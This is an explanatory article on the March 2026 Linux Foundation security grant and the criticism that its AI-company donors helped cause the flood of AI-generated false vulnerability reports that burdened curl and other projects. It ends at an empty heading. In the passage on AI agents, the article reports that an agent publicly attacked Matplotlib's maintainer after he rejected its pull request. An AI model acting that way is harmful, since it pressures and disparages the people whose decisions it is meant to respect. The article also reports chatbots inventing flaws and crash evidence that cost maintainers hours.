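# Criticism of the AI companies that funded the Linux Foundation's March 2026 security grant

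## How AI-generated reports overwhelmed maintainers before March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open source software, announced $12.5 million in donations from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The donors meant the money to help open source maintainers cope with a flood of AI-generated security reports that had begun more than two years earlier. Critics replied that the donors had helped cause the problem, that the gift was public relations, and that the sum was trivial next to what they spend on AI.

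### What maintainers do with a vulnerability report

Anyone may read, use and change the code of open source software. Each project depends on its maintainers, who review proposed changes, fix faults and publish new versions. Many are unpaid volunteers. One of the best-known maintainers is Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a tool and code library for moving data across networks. Phones, cars, games consoles and operating systems all contain curl, and Stenberg estimates that it has 20 to 30 billion installations. The project has one full-time employee. In the slides for a talk at FOSDEM, a yearly developers' conference in Brussels, Stenberg noted that most open source projects have a single maintainer, and that many run on spare time and too little money (*Open Source Security in spite of AI*, 2026).

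A vulnerability report tells a project that its code has a flaw an attacker could use. Under curl's published disclosure policy, the sender files the report on HackerOne, a commercial platform that receives such reports for many projects and companies. Only a few trusted people can see it there. Someone on the security team replies so that the sender knows a human has seen it. The team then investigates the claim and either rejects it, with reasons, or accepts it and grades it low, medium, high or critical. Deciding whether a report is true, how serious it is and who should act on it is called triage.

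For a serious flaw the team then writes a fix in private and drafts an advisory explaining which versions are at risk. It gives the flaw a CVE number, which is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and warns the makers of Linux distributions up to a week ahead. Fix and advisory come out together. The secrecy keeps attackers from using the flaw before anyone can install the repair. (curl now sends milder flaws to its public bug tracker instead.)

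A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities. curl opened its programme in April 2019, at first with donated money and later with money from the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund. In late 2024, Stenberg reported, the programme paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. It offered $10,000 for a critical flaw, but no report had reached that grade. In return, the project gets the attention of skilled researchers. The best of them know the network protocols and the curl code well enough to notice where the code departs from the protocols, and some write their own tools to test it with malformed input. One researcher, Harry Sintonen, had earned $29,620 for 25 reports.

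The bounty also drew people hoping for an easy payment. In the first year most of the reports to curl were rubbish, and the team quickly threw out about 80% of them because they concerned things the bounty explicitly excluded. Many people reported that anyone could edit the project's wiki, the sort of report that takes a maintainer a minute or two to handle.

### Why checking costs more than writing

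Before chatbots, anyone who wanted to send a credible report had to spend hours in the code first. In the FOSDEM talk, Stenberg likened this to a contract in which the sender puts in time and the project does the same in return. With a chatbot, the sender can paste in some code, ask it to find a security problem and make it sound dreadful, and get a long, fluent report within minutes, without having to understand the programming language or run the program.

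The maintainer's share of the work in handling a report has not changed, and an early public case shows what it involves. On 28 December 2023, the HackerOne user hackers_ (2024) claimed in *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* that curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, contained a buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a stretch of memory than fits there and overwrites whatever lies next to it, which can let an attacker run their own code. The user linked to a line that called strcpy, a function notorious for copying text without checking its length, and proposed a safer replacement. The report listed three "steps to reproduce", but none included an actual request that would trigger the fault.

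In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg wrote that the report looked better than the average first message because it had details, good English and a ready-made fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. He sent the standard acknowledgement. Nineteen minutes later, having read the code three times without finding the overflow, he asked where exactly it would occur. The sender replied with more invented details. After asking several more times, Stenberg closed the report that afternoon as not applicable because there was no overflow. A reader commenting under the post pointed out that the lines around the copy already do the checking that the safer function would have done.

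Nothing on the surface of that report showed it was false, and Stenberg said that "the better the crap, the longer time and the more energy" it takes. Refuting the report took as much work as confirming it would have, and he also had to keep up a conversation with someone who may have been pasting his questions into a chatbot. The replies had several of the usual signs of this, but he was never certain.

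By 2025 senders could fake the evidence as well. In HackerOne's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), dated 4 May, the sender claimed that two data streams in HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, would corrupt curl's memory and crash it if each was set to depend on the other. The report included a patch for a test server, code to carry out the attack, and a rule that would let network monitors detect it. It also included a transcript from a debugger, a program for inspecting software as it runs, that appeared to show the crash. Such a transcript used to be decent evidence that somebody had run the code. At FOSDEM Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report. The function in which the sender had supposedly halted the program does not exist in curl, so the whole debugging session was made up, including the contents of the processor's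 registers.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) complained that the trend of AI-generated reports was not slowing down. Stenberg roughly estimated that each report occupies three or four of the curl security team's seven members for about 30 minutes each, and sometimes for as long as three hours, which adds up to between one and a half and twelve hours of work per report. Eight reports had come in the week before. Stenberg works on curl full time and can absorb the lost time, but some of the others may have three hours a week for the project, and one bad report can use up all of it.

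News coverage repeats a similar figure from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry body within the Linux Foundation. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, he spoke of a maintainer losing "two to eight hours of unbudgeted, unallocated time" to a report. He meant this more as an illustration than a measurement, but it seems about right given Stenberg's numbers. Robinson also estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at one time. At two to eight hours each, a hundred reports would fill five to twenty working weeks.

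Those hours come out of the project's other work. Stenberg's team, like most, puts security ahead of everything else, so a false alarm delays fixes for real bugs. Teams also cannot safely skim the reports. Many honest senders use AI to translate or polish their English, so machine-sounding prose is poor evidence that a claim is false, and a tired maintainer who rejects everything written that way will eventually reject a report of a real vulnerability.

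### curl, from the first complaint to the end of the bounty

Stenberg's first public complaint, in January 2024, was fairly mild. It covered the WebSocket case and a report from the autumn of 2023, whose sender falsely claimed that details of a serious curl flaw had leaked before their official publication. The sender volunteered that the finding came from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which made it easy to dismiss. Stenberg expected that working AI tools for finding flaws would eventually appear, but that more rubbish would come first.

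For most of that year he still considered the bounty a great success, and he said so that autumn in a review of its statistics. He wrote that bad reports were "usually not a problem", because the worse they were, the faster the team could close them, but that enough well-made but worthless reports could bring the project to a halt. By December he was losing patience. In a reply quoted in The Register's *Open source projects drown in bad bug reports penned by AI*, he told one sender that curl was getting AI slop "regularly and at volume" and that he was determined to act against it.

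In May 2025, Stenberg began requiring every sender to state whether an AI had found the problem or written the text, and the team would immediately ban anyone whose report it judged to be slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote, comparing the reports to an attack that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. He added that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. Neither measure did much. Stenberg later told the FOSDEM audience that three or four senders answered the question honestly, and after that nobody admitted to using AI. People he banned could open a new account the next day, which also let them escape the lower reputation score HackerOne gives users when a project rejects their report.

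Public ridicule was the other deterrent. Stenberg kept an online list of slop reports, with 21 entries by July 2025, and mocked the worst of them on social media. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, reproduces a notice in which the project warned that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. The shaming affected serious researchers, who were already careful, rather than the people it was aimed at. These researchers told Stenberg that they now double-checked their findings before sending them. He also had doubts about the method. In January 2026 one of his targets accused him of ruining their professional life. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, thought this exaggerated because the person was known only by an alias, but he conceded that such a sender might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

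Stenberg has periodically published counts of curl's reports since the bounty began. He published the earliest in his review of its first year. *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (Stenberg, 2022), a post about an unrelated false alarm, gives the next count in a look back over two years.

| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 112 | 6 | 5% |
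| Two years to March 2022 | 129 | 17 | 13% |
| April 2019 to start of 2024 | 415 | 64 | 15% |
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 73 | 15% |
| 2025 | no total published | no total published | below 5% |

The share in the last row, which journalists quote, is a sharp drop from the years just before. It was about as low in the bounty's first year, but nobody on the team talked of being under attack then. The time it took to get rid of a bad report had changed since, and the volume had risen from an average of about six reports a month up to late 2024 to about two a week in the first half of 2025.

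The share of bad reports that came from AI is also hard to determine. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were plain AI slop and about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Some of the remaining three quarters described ordinary bugs. Others were what he called human slop, though he suspected that AI had misled many of their senders too, less visibly. For late 2025 and early 2026 he put the slop share at anywhere from 30 to 70% and said the exact rate was hard to assess. Part of the fall in valid reports may have nothing to do with AI. Stenberg suggested that five years of paid searching had already turned up the easy flaws.

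The pressure peaked over the winter. In the last full week of December, curl received nine reports, of which one was real. AI was now involved in nearly all of them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, and almost always made them longer than necessary. The longest that week was 736 lines, when 20 would have been enough. At the start of the week of 12 January, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, and working through them "took a good while". Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. By that Friday, curl had received twenty reports in sixteen days, more than four times the rate of the previous spring.

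On 14 January Stenberg proposed a change to curl's documentation that would end the bug bounty, and the press reported it before he announced it. He announced the decision on 26 January in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), calling it "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". Payments would stop on 31 January. The programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Stenberg blamed AI slop for its end, but he also said that reports that were not obvious slop had got worse, and he presumed AI had misled their senders too. He added that more people were arguing for the importance of their findings without helping to fix them. He had considered charging senders a small fee but decided against it, because international payments and refunds would make more work and would shut out some people with real findings.

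In the project's new policy text, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. Stenberg himself was less sure. Many of the people he banned were upset and seemed to believe they had been helping, and he thought AI marketing had persuaded them that a chatbot will find a security hole if asked for one. If so, removing the money would not stop them, as he said in advance. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) confirmed that the rewards were still gone when curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, after a month of taking reports through GitHub.

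### How far the problem had spread

There is some evidence that curl was an unusual case. HackerOne compared it with other open source projects that pay bounties on the platform, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that over the year to January 2026 the volume of reports to curl rose sharply while the others' stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg took this as a sign that money was a large part of the explanation, but the comparison does not really support him, since the other projects paid bounties too. Something else set curl apart, and its fame may have contributed.

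Projects without bug bounties also received slop reports. The best-known early warning came from Seth Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. In *Slop security reports for open source* (2024), Larson described a "concerning trend" across several projects for which he does triage, and urged maintainers to treat such reports as if they were malicious. He blamed chatbots, careless use of scanning tools and unthinking senders. Python has no bounty, "and yet we still get some", Larson said in IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025). He guessed that these senders wanted credit for finding a bug with as little work as possible. He doubted that any technical filter would solve the problem at scale and proposed shaming people instead, though Stenberg's experience some months later showed that shaming achieves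 little.

Larson counted fewer than ten such reports a month at the time, but he worried about what would happen when they reached people with less support. A maintainer who works alone and has never heard of slop reports may spend days on one before suspecting anything. Larson thought few things were more likely to drive volunteers out of security work.

Other projects have since described much larger increases. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau recalled that the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, used to get two or three reports a week. That later rose to about ten, and Tarreau attributed all of the increase to AI slop. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), written for the Linux news site LWN, describes an audience member at Stenberg's talk who said that their project had seen a 600% increase without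 ever having offered a bounty, and who asked what they were supposed to switch off.

The maintainers of Node.js, software for running JavaScript outside a web browser, received more than 30 security reports between 15 December and 15 January, which they said was more than they could handle. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* gives the usual figure as six or seven a month. To restrict who could submit reports, the project began to require a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how good a person's past reports have been (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Newcomers with no score could still send a few reports until 19 February, when the project ended that option and told them to contact the security team through a chat channel.

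The quality of the Node.js reports is a little uncertain. In its own notice, the project referred to "low-quality reports" without mentioning AI. Its parent organisation, the OpenJS Foundation (2026), later described all 30-odd as invalid and linked the trend to a surge in AI-generated submissions. HackerOne's comparison covered a whole year, and Node probably looked calm in it because the burst came only in the last few weeks. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* dates the start of AI-driven volume even later, to February 2026, and describes January as a "human-only submission era". That is plainly wrong for curl, whose list of AI slop on the same platform goes back to 2023. The company may mean the month when automated reports began to overwhelm its customers in general.

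Also in February, AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, began to get public attention for this. According to Axios, an open source agent called OpenClaw had let almost anyone set up software that searches projects for bugs and submits what it finds unattended. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, was not accepting submissions from agents, and its maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's pull request, which is a proposed code change rather than a vulnerability report. The agent then reportedly published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "ego and insecurity", and apologised the next day. curl had no such trouble with pull requests because about 200 automated checks have to pass before a person looks at one, but vulnerability reports are written in prose and can't be tested this way.

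By then some of the AI-assisted reports were accurate, and curl alone had fixed more than a hundred bugs found by AI tools, which made blanket bans harder to defend. Node's rule shuts out talented beginners along with spammers, and Stenberg said at FOSDEM that any way of limiting bad reports makes it harder to send good ones. Larson had argued in December 2024 that security work could not keep falling on a handful of maintainers, and that one answer was to pay for staff. He gave the example of his own job, which was funded by Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open source security work.

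## What the grant of 17 March 2026 promised

The Linux Foundation put Alpha-Omega, through which Larson's salary is also paid, in charge of the grant together with OpenSSF. In its press release, the Linux Foundation (2026) said in broad terms that the two would work directly with maintainers, fit new security tools into each project's existing practices, and help maintainers manage the growing demand for security work. It explained that AI was speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities and that maintainers faced an "unprecedented influx of security findings" without the means to triage and fix them.

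In its release, the foundation did not say how long the money should last, how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would divide it, what they would spend it on, or what result would count as success. It is also unclear whether the donors had already paid. The foundation called the money "grants", while two Google vice presidents wrote in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) that the companies were "pledging" it. Alpha-Omega puts its annual budget at over $7 million. At that rate, the grant would last less than two years, even if OpenSSF took none of it.

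### Who gave how much

AWS was the only donor to state the size of its own share in the release. Stormy Peters, its head of open source strategy and marketing, said it was investing an additional $2.5 million. The seven names in the announcement belong to five corporate groups, and Google's post lists them that way, with "Microsoft/GitHub" as a single donor. Five shares of $2.5 million would add up to the full $12.5 million.

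An equal split is still an inference, but two other facts support it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. (Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to an unreleased Anthropic model to search important software for flaws.) The foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), gave the same figure in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Neither Anthropic nor Zemlin linked the donation to the March grant. It is probably the same money, since the amount and the recipients match, but it could be a second gift. OpenSSF's *Microsoft and Google commit $5 million in continued funding for Alpha-Omega* also records a precedent, an earlier renewal to which each company contributed $2.5 million.

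If the companies split the grant equally, Microsoft and Google gave no more in March 2026 than in that renewal, and the total was larger because more companies took part. AWS described Anthropic and OpenAI as new members of Alpha-Omega. The other three groups had been funding its work for years, so part of the grant looks like the continuation of an existing programme.

### How the funders described the cause

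In the press release, the foundation attributed many of the "findings" to "automated systems" without saying who makes those systems. "Findings" can include invented bugs as well as real ones. The word "slop" does not appear, and nobody quoted in the release mentions that many of the reports are false.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, was blunter. He said that grant funding alone would not solve "the problem that AI tools are causing today" for open source security teams, and that OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers with triage. Kroah-Hartman has some stake in the matter, because Alpha-Omega pays for security engineers who work on the kernel, and he praised those engineers in Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). But he was the only person in the release who spoke for a project that receives the reports. OpenSSF (2026) repeated his point in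 nearly the same words in its own post that day, without naming him.

Among the donors, Peters came closest to naming the source of the problem. "The same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them," she said, if the industry and the open source security community worked together. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft said that AI was accelerating both software development and the discovery of vulnerabilities, and that the industry had to step up. The security chiefs of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two donors whose main business is AI models, praised open source and its maintainers but did not mention AI-generated reports. No donor said that people had used its products to write slop reports.

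The AWS and Google blog posts differ more than the joint announcement suggests. AWS wrote openly of "AI slop" and noted that some projects had stopped accepting outside contributions to keep out AI-generated pull requests. It also warned that AI models were starting to find real flaws faster than security researchers could. It cited Anthropic, another donor, which had reported the month before that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open source projects. AWS expected the difficulty to grow "as more advanced models are released" and promised tools to help maintainers confirm and fix real flaws while filtering out bad submissions.

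Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that the money would help turn "a flood of AI-generated findings" into fast action. They also wrote of a new generation of AI-driven threats. In their account, flaws have become easy to find and the main shortage is of fixes. That is fair when the reports are true. They said nothing about false reports, which contain nothing to fix and which maintainers need a quicker way to reject.

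Both companies used the grant to promote their own products. Google named Big Sleep, an AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which repairs them, and said both had proved effective on its own systems. It also invited open source projects to apply for a third tool, Sec-Gemini. AWS listed a service for running AI models, a framework for building agents and a coding tool, most of which have little to do with triage.

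### The record of Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF

OpenSSF dates from 2020 and had 117 member organisations by the end of 2025. It runs working groups, free training courses and shared security tools. OpenSSF (2022) announced Alpha-Omega in February 2022, after a meeting with government and industry leaders at the White House. Microsoft and Google supplied the first $5 million, and AWS joined them later. The name refers to two methods. Alpha is leverage, which means paying for security work at a few organisations that much other software depends on. Omega is scale, which means using automation to try to find and fix flaws across thousands of projects.

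The donors have a large say in how both bodies operate. According to Alpha-Omega's report for 2024, its leadership team was one employee each from Microsoft, Google and AWS, plus Michael Winser, who co-founded the project while at Google and now works independently. The team had made every significant decision unanimously. OpenSSF has a much broader board, with 20 members listed in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Four work for Microsoft, Google, AWS and GitHub, and most of the others work for banks, other technology companies and open source organisations. Russinovich chairs the board, so he spoke for a donor in the press release while leading the board of a body that would manage the donation.

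By March 2026 Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation. The yearly figures add up to less. Alpha-Omega counted nearly $8.6 million from its launch to the end of 2024, and its post about the new money, *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*, reported over $7 million paid out in 2025. OpenSSF's figure for 2025 is lower, at $5.8 million for 14 projects. That leaves more than $4 million for the first eleven weeks of 2026, unless the $20 million includes grants that projects had not yet spent. It may well include them, because in 2024 Alpha-Omega began to assign money to the year in which a project uses it.

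About half of the 2025 money, over $3.5 million, paid for security engineers at major open source foundations. Another $1.75 million went to package registries, where programmers download ready-made code, and $1.25 million paid for more than 60 security audits. Alpha-Omega reported that over 91% of donations reached grant recipients in 2024.

Alpha-Omega seems to be most effective when it funds staff. Before it began funding the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, three part-time volunteers handled security for Rust and could only react to problems as they came up. The money paid for two full-time engineers. By 2025 the foundation had fully introduced Trusted Publishing on its package registry, which lets developers release code without storing long-lived passwords or keys that an attacker could steal. AWS also credits Alpha-Omega's funding with fixing two high-severity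 vulnerabilities in Node.js. But Alpha-Omega was paying for a Node.js security engineer as early as 2024, and the reports of the winter of 2025–26 still overwhelmed the project.

Alpha-Omega's attempts to improve security at scale went less well. One of its goals for 2024 was to rid the top 10,000 open source projects of critical vulnerabilities. It arranged scans of over 9,000 projects for the most common kinds of vulnerability, which produced just over 70 reports of vulnerabilities and other bugs. It had also hoped to get large numbers of projects to adopt better security practices, and admitted that it "did not get this done". Maintainers of smaller projects, many of whom already worked nights and weekends, would be reluctant to take on "even more work". Alpha-Omega concluded that the problem was still a human one and that "adding money isn't a quick fix". It made more progress when the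 maintainers of one large project, Apache Airflow, personally contacted the people behind the software Airflow depends on.

### What Alpha-Omega planned to do with the money

Alpha-Omega's post contains the targets that the press release lacks. It set three objectives:

1. Help critical projects use AI to find and fix exploitable flaws quickly, with tools that suit each project's way of working.
2. Help at least 10,000 critical projects apply advanced AI security tools before attackers can widely obtain the same capabilities.
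3. Make at least 100,000 maintainers aware of such tools and able to use them, through workshops, conference talks and free guidance.

The post gives no dates or budget for any of these. The figure of 10,000 projects dates from 2022, when OpenSSF announced Alpha-Omega as a way to improve the security of that many, but the method had changed. Alpha-Omega's average grant in 2024 was about $227,000, and $12.5 million would pay for only about 55 of that size. Reaching 10,000 projects therefore meant handing out tools and advice, which maintainers would have to find the time to learn. This is close to what the owners of small projects had balked at in 2024. Alpha-Omega evidently saw the risk, because it promised to keep the burden on maintainers low and wrote that the real test would be execution.

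None of the three objectives deals directly with the reports that outsiders send in. The post mentions "AI slop" only as something Alpha-Omega's own tools should avoid producing. There is a reasonable argument for this approach, because a project that finds and fixes its flaws first will receive fewer true reports about them later, but it does not reduce the number of false ones. OpenSSF did promise help with triaging AI-generated reports, so the two bodies may have meant to divide the work, though neither said so.

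The second objective is also hard to reconcile with AWS's statement on the same day that potential attackers already had "equal access to powerful AI models". Defenders can only get a head start with models that the public cannot yet use. Anthropic offered this kind of access in April through Project Glasswing, whose partners included the Linux Foundation.

### GitHub's separate commitments

GitHub hosts the code of a large share of open source projects, and many of them also receive vulnerability reports there. GitHub announced its part in the grant, along with two commitments of its own, in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

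The larger was an additional $5.5 million for the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which trains maintainers in security and pays them to take part. The fund had already supported 138 projects. This sum is separate from the $12.5 million. GitHub described it as "Azure credits and funding" but did not give the split. The credits can only be spent on Azure, the cloud computing service of GitHub's parent company, Microsoft. The terms for the next group of projects, due to start in late April, give some idea of the proportions. Each project would get $10,000 in cash, $100,000 in Azure credits, three weeks of security education and a subscription to Copilot Pro, GitHub's AI coding assistant. On those terms, $5.5 million would cover 50 projects, which would receive a total of $500,000 in cash.

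GitHub also said it would improve private vulnerability reporting, which lets outsiders tell a project about a flaw confidentially, to reduce the burden of low-quality reports. Of everything the funders announced that day, this came closest to addressing Stenberg and Larson's complaints, because it concerned the channel through which projects receive reports. GitHub gave no funding amount or date for the improvements.

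## What the critics said, and whether the funders caused the flood

Much of the trade press reported the grant as the Linux Foundation had presented it. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* described the donors as companies trying to get rid of false reports. The German site heise online gave a similar account in *AI Slop vs. Open Source*, but described the problem as a flood of code changes, whereas the foundation had announced help with security findings. Even friendly outlets blamed AI. IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) included a joke that maintainers had lately seen "more bugs than a hot trash can, thanks to AI tools". The critics added that the companies giving the money also make such tools.

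### Who the critics were

Sourav Rudra made the charge in *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security*, published on 19 March by It's FOSS, a Linux news site that asks readers for money to stay independent of big technology companies. In the full headline, Rudra accused the companies of paying to repair something that their own products had "helped create". Rudra wrote that AI tools were producing security findings, some true and some invented, faster than maintainers could deal with them. As evidence, Rudra cited Kroah-Hartman's remark about the problem AI tools were causing and the story of curl's bounty, but neither connects the reports to a particular company's products.

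Rudra called the grant "at least a step in the right direction" and hoped it would set a precedent, but complained that the "deep-pocketed AI giants need to do better".

The business technology site The Stack criticized the size of the gift. Its article *7 tech companies worth trillions pledge $12.5m to open source security* carried a photograph of an actor playing Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*.

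Roy Schestowitz posts on Tux Machines, a site that collects links about Linux and free software, often with a short comment. In one headline, the site accused OpenAI of "Riding the Linux Brand for Self-Promotion", and the line below called this a "PR charade", but neither mentioned the grant. Schestowitz also writes for Techrights. In a late April 2026 headline, apparently about the grant, Techrights claimed that Microsoft had paid the foundation "to Advance Slop" in the name of security, and blamed "slop" bug reports for the removal of more than 100,000 lines of code from Linux. But by then Kroah-Hartman had said that the AI-made reports reaching the kernel were real.

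The following month, in *Jim Zemlin/Linux Foundation Selling Anthropic Slop After Getting Bribed for Slop Marketing*, Schestowitz (2026) criticized the foundation's support for Project Glasswing. He offered no evidence of a bribe, and the donations were public. He seems to call it bribery whenever the foundation takes a company's money and then praises its products.

The article is more useful for the mailing list messages it reproduces. In one, Akira Urushibata complained that most maintainers had still not heard of Zemlin's offer of AI tools a month after he made it. Urushibata also doubted that the foundation knows which projects matter most, a reasonable worry about any programme that promises to help "critical" projects. The foundation's list of the world's most critical open source projects has little in common with the basic packages of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and includes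 a game engine.

Another correspondent, who signed as Lars, pointed out that the foundation spends about $8.4 million, less than 3% of its budget, on the Linux kernel. Lars took this as proof that companies had captured the foundation and were spending the rest on "really odd things", including Glasswing. The figures come from the foundation's report for 2025, before Glasswing existed. The largest item, at 64%, is support for projects. The foundation has more than 1,300 of them, according to IT Brew, so one would expect the kernel's share to be small.

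Suspicion of AI companies' gifts to the Linux Foundation was already common by March. In December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block launched the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, as a neutral home for standards that AI agents use. Brian Fagioli, founder of the technology site NERDS.xyz, objected that the companies were keeping their models and training data closed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Joins the Linux Foundation's New Agentic AI Foundation* quotes him calling the donated software the "safest, least threatening pieces" of what they had. OSnews' *follow the money especially in open source* also treated the Linux Foundation's funding as part of a wider dependence on AI money. Neither text is about the security grant, but both show why some readers distrusted it from the start.

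### The causal argument

None of these critics set out the causal argument in full. It can be put together as follows:

1. AI tools let a person produce a convincing vulnerability report with almost no work or understanding.
2. Many people did so, and maintainers could not check the results as fast as they arrived.
3. The funders make and sell many of the most widely used AI tools.
4. A company shares responsibility for harm that its product makes easy, if it could have foreseen the harm and reduced it.
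5. The funders therefore share responsibility for the flood.

The telecoms company Orange argues in *open source ai slop triggers a governance and attention crisis for maintainers* that writing a patch used to take work, which was evidence that the writer understood the project. Language models have cut the effort of producing a plausible contribution "to virtually zero", so a maintainer can no longer infer anything from the fact that someone submitted one. Orange was writing about contributions of every kind, but Stenberg makes the same complaint about vulnerability reports.

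The facts about AI tools and overworked maintainers are hard to dispute. Peters of AWS practically conceded them when she said that the models creating the challenges could also solve them. The argument depends much more on the principle about responsibility and on whether the funders could have reduced the harm.

The phrase "helped create" also covers several accusations, and the evidence for each is very different. It could mean that the funders sent false reports themselves, that other people used their products to do so, that the funders could have limited this and chose not to, or that they profited from it.

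### Who sent the reports, and with which models

There is no sign that any of the funders sent slop reports. Google and Anthropic use AI to look for flaws in other people's code, but Anthropic said it had validated its findings, and accurate reports create a different kind of work. In the documented cases, individuals sent the reports through HackerOne, usually under an alias.

It is much more likely that people used the funders' products. In the autumn of 2023, someone sent curl a false report of a leak and admitted that it came from Google's Bard. This directly links a funder's product to a false report, but it is only one report.

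Nobody appears to have published a count of slop reports by model, and one would be difficult to make. Hardly anyone answered honestly when curl asked whether they had used AI at all. A maintainer can sometimes recognise a chatbot's style, but the style doesn't reliably identify the model, and many people paste text through more than one tool.

Without a count, the best evidence is how widely people use each company's products. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic offer some of the most popular chatbots and coding assistants. Some of the slop almost certainly came from these products, and most of it may well have. Other companies also sell capable models, and some, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have released models that anyone can download and run. OpenClaw, the agent that Axios blamed for making the problem worse, is open source, and whoever sets it up chooses which model it uses. If the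 funders had withdrawn their products in 2024, the flood would very likely still have come, though probably later and smaller at first.

The availability of chatbots also can't explain the whole pattern. Everyone had access to the same products in 2025, yet in HackerOne's comparison only curl saw a sharp rise in reports. Bad reports were already common in the first year of curl's bounty, before chatbots. AI made bad reports easier to write and slower to reject, so "helped create" is fair, but "created" would be too strong.

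### The senders' own choices

A chatbot's report reaches a maintainer only because a person decides to send it or sets up an agent to send reports unattended. The sender could have run the code first. In the WebSocket case, the sender could also have stopped when Stenberg first asked where the overflow was.

Some of these people probably knew their reports were false. The sender of the HTTP/3 report supplied an invented debugging session that anyone could have exposed by trying to repeat it. Others seem to have been sincere. Robinson told Axios that many senders now lack the basic knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. People without that knowledge cannot tell a good finding from a bad one.

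The distinction affects how much blame the AI companies deserve. If someone uses a chatbot to deceive a maintainer for money, most of the blame belongs to that person. But when a beginner asks in good faith whether some code is safe and the chatbot reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the product has failed at the task its maker advertised, and the maintainer has to deal with the false report. Stenberg's remarks about the people he banned suggest that the group acting in good faith is fairly large, though nobody has measured it.

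People can use the same tools carefully. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 23, 2026* featured an article on how to find and fix bugs with language models without adding to maintainers' burnout. The curl project had also fixed many bugs that AI tools found. This is good evidence that the harm depends on how people use the tools, but it does not absolve the toolmakers, because a careless user can do a lot of damage without extra skill or money.

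### Bounties and reporting platforms

Simple arithmetic shows the payment motive. curl paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw. Suppose a chatbot's report takes five minutes to produce and has a one in a hundred chance of earning that sum. Each report is then worth $5 on average to the sender, or $60 an hour. By Stenberg's estimate, each report takes the curl team between one and a half and twelve hours to handle, so a hundred of them would use up 150 to 1,200 hours for a single $500 payment. The odds here are invented, and worse odds would reduce the sender's expected earnings, but they would have to be very bad before someone with free time and a free chatbot lost anything by trying.

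The end of curl's bounty on 31 January 2026 looks like a natural test of what drove the flood of reports. If the main motive was money, the number of reports should have fallen and the share of real ones should have risen. If the cause was reputation or honest error, the flood should have continued.

Comparing curl's reports before and after that date would not settle the matter, because two other things changed at nearly the same time. curl moved its reports to GitHub and back to HackerOne within about a month, so people sending them had to switch channels twice. Reports were also improving across open source. In a conversation from late March that Willison quotes, Kroah-Hartman said that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched" from slop to real findings. Fewer false reports to curl that spring could therefore mean that the payments had attracted them, or that the tools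 had improved. A rise in the total number of reports would be just as ambiguous.

Comparing projects is more informative. Python received slop reports without paying a bounty, while Ruby and Rails paid bounties and saw no rise like curl's. Evidently a flood of reports can happen without bounties, and bounties do not always cause one. They probably made curl's flood worse, since a famous project that pays is an obvious target, but Stenberg was right to expect that ending them would not stop everyone.

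Reporting platforms also had some control. HackerOne let people whom curl had banned return under new accounts, even though it could filter senders by their past record, as Node.js later did by requiring a minimum score. HackerOne was not one of the funders, and its part in the problem weakens any claim that the AI companies alone were to blame.

### Whether the AI companies could have limited it

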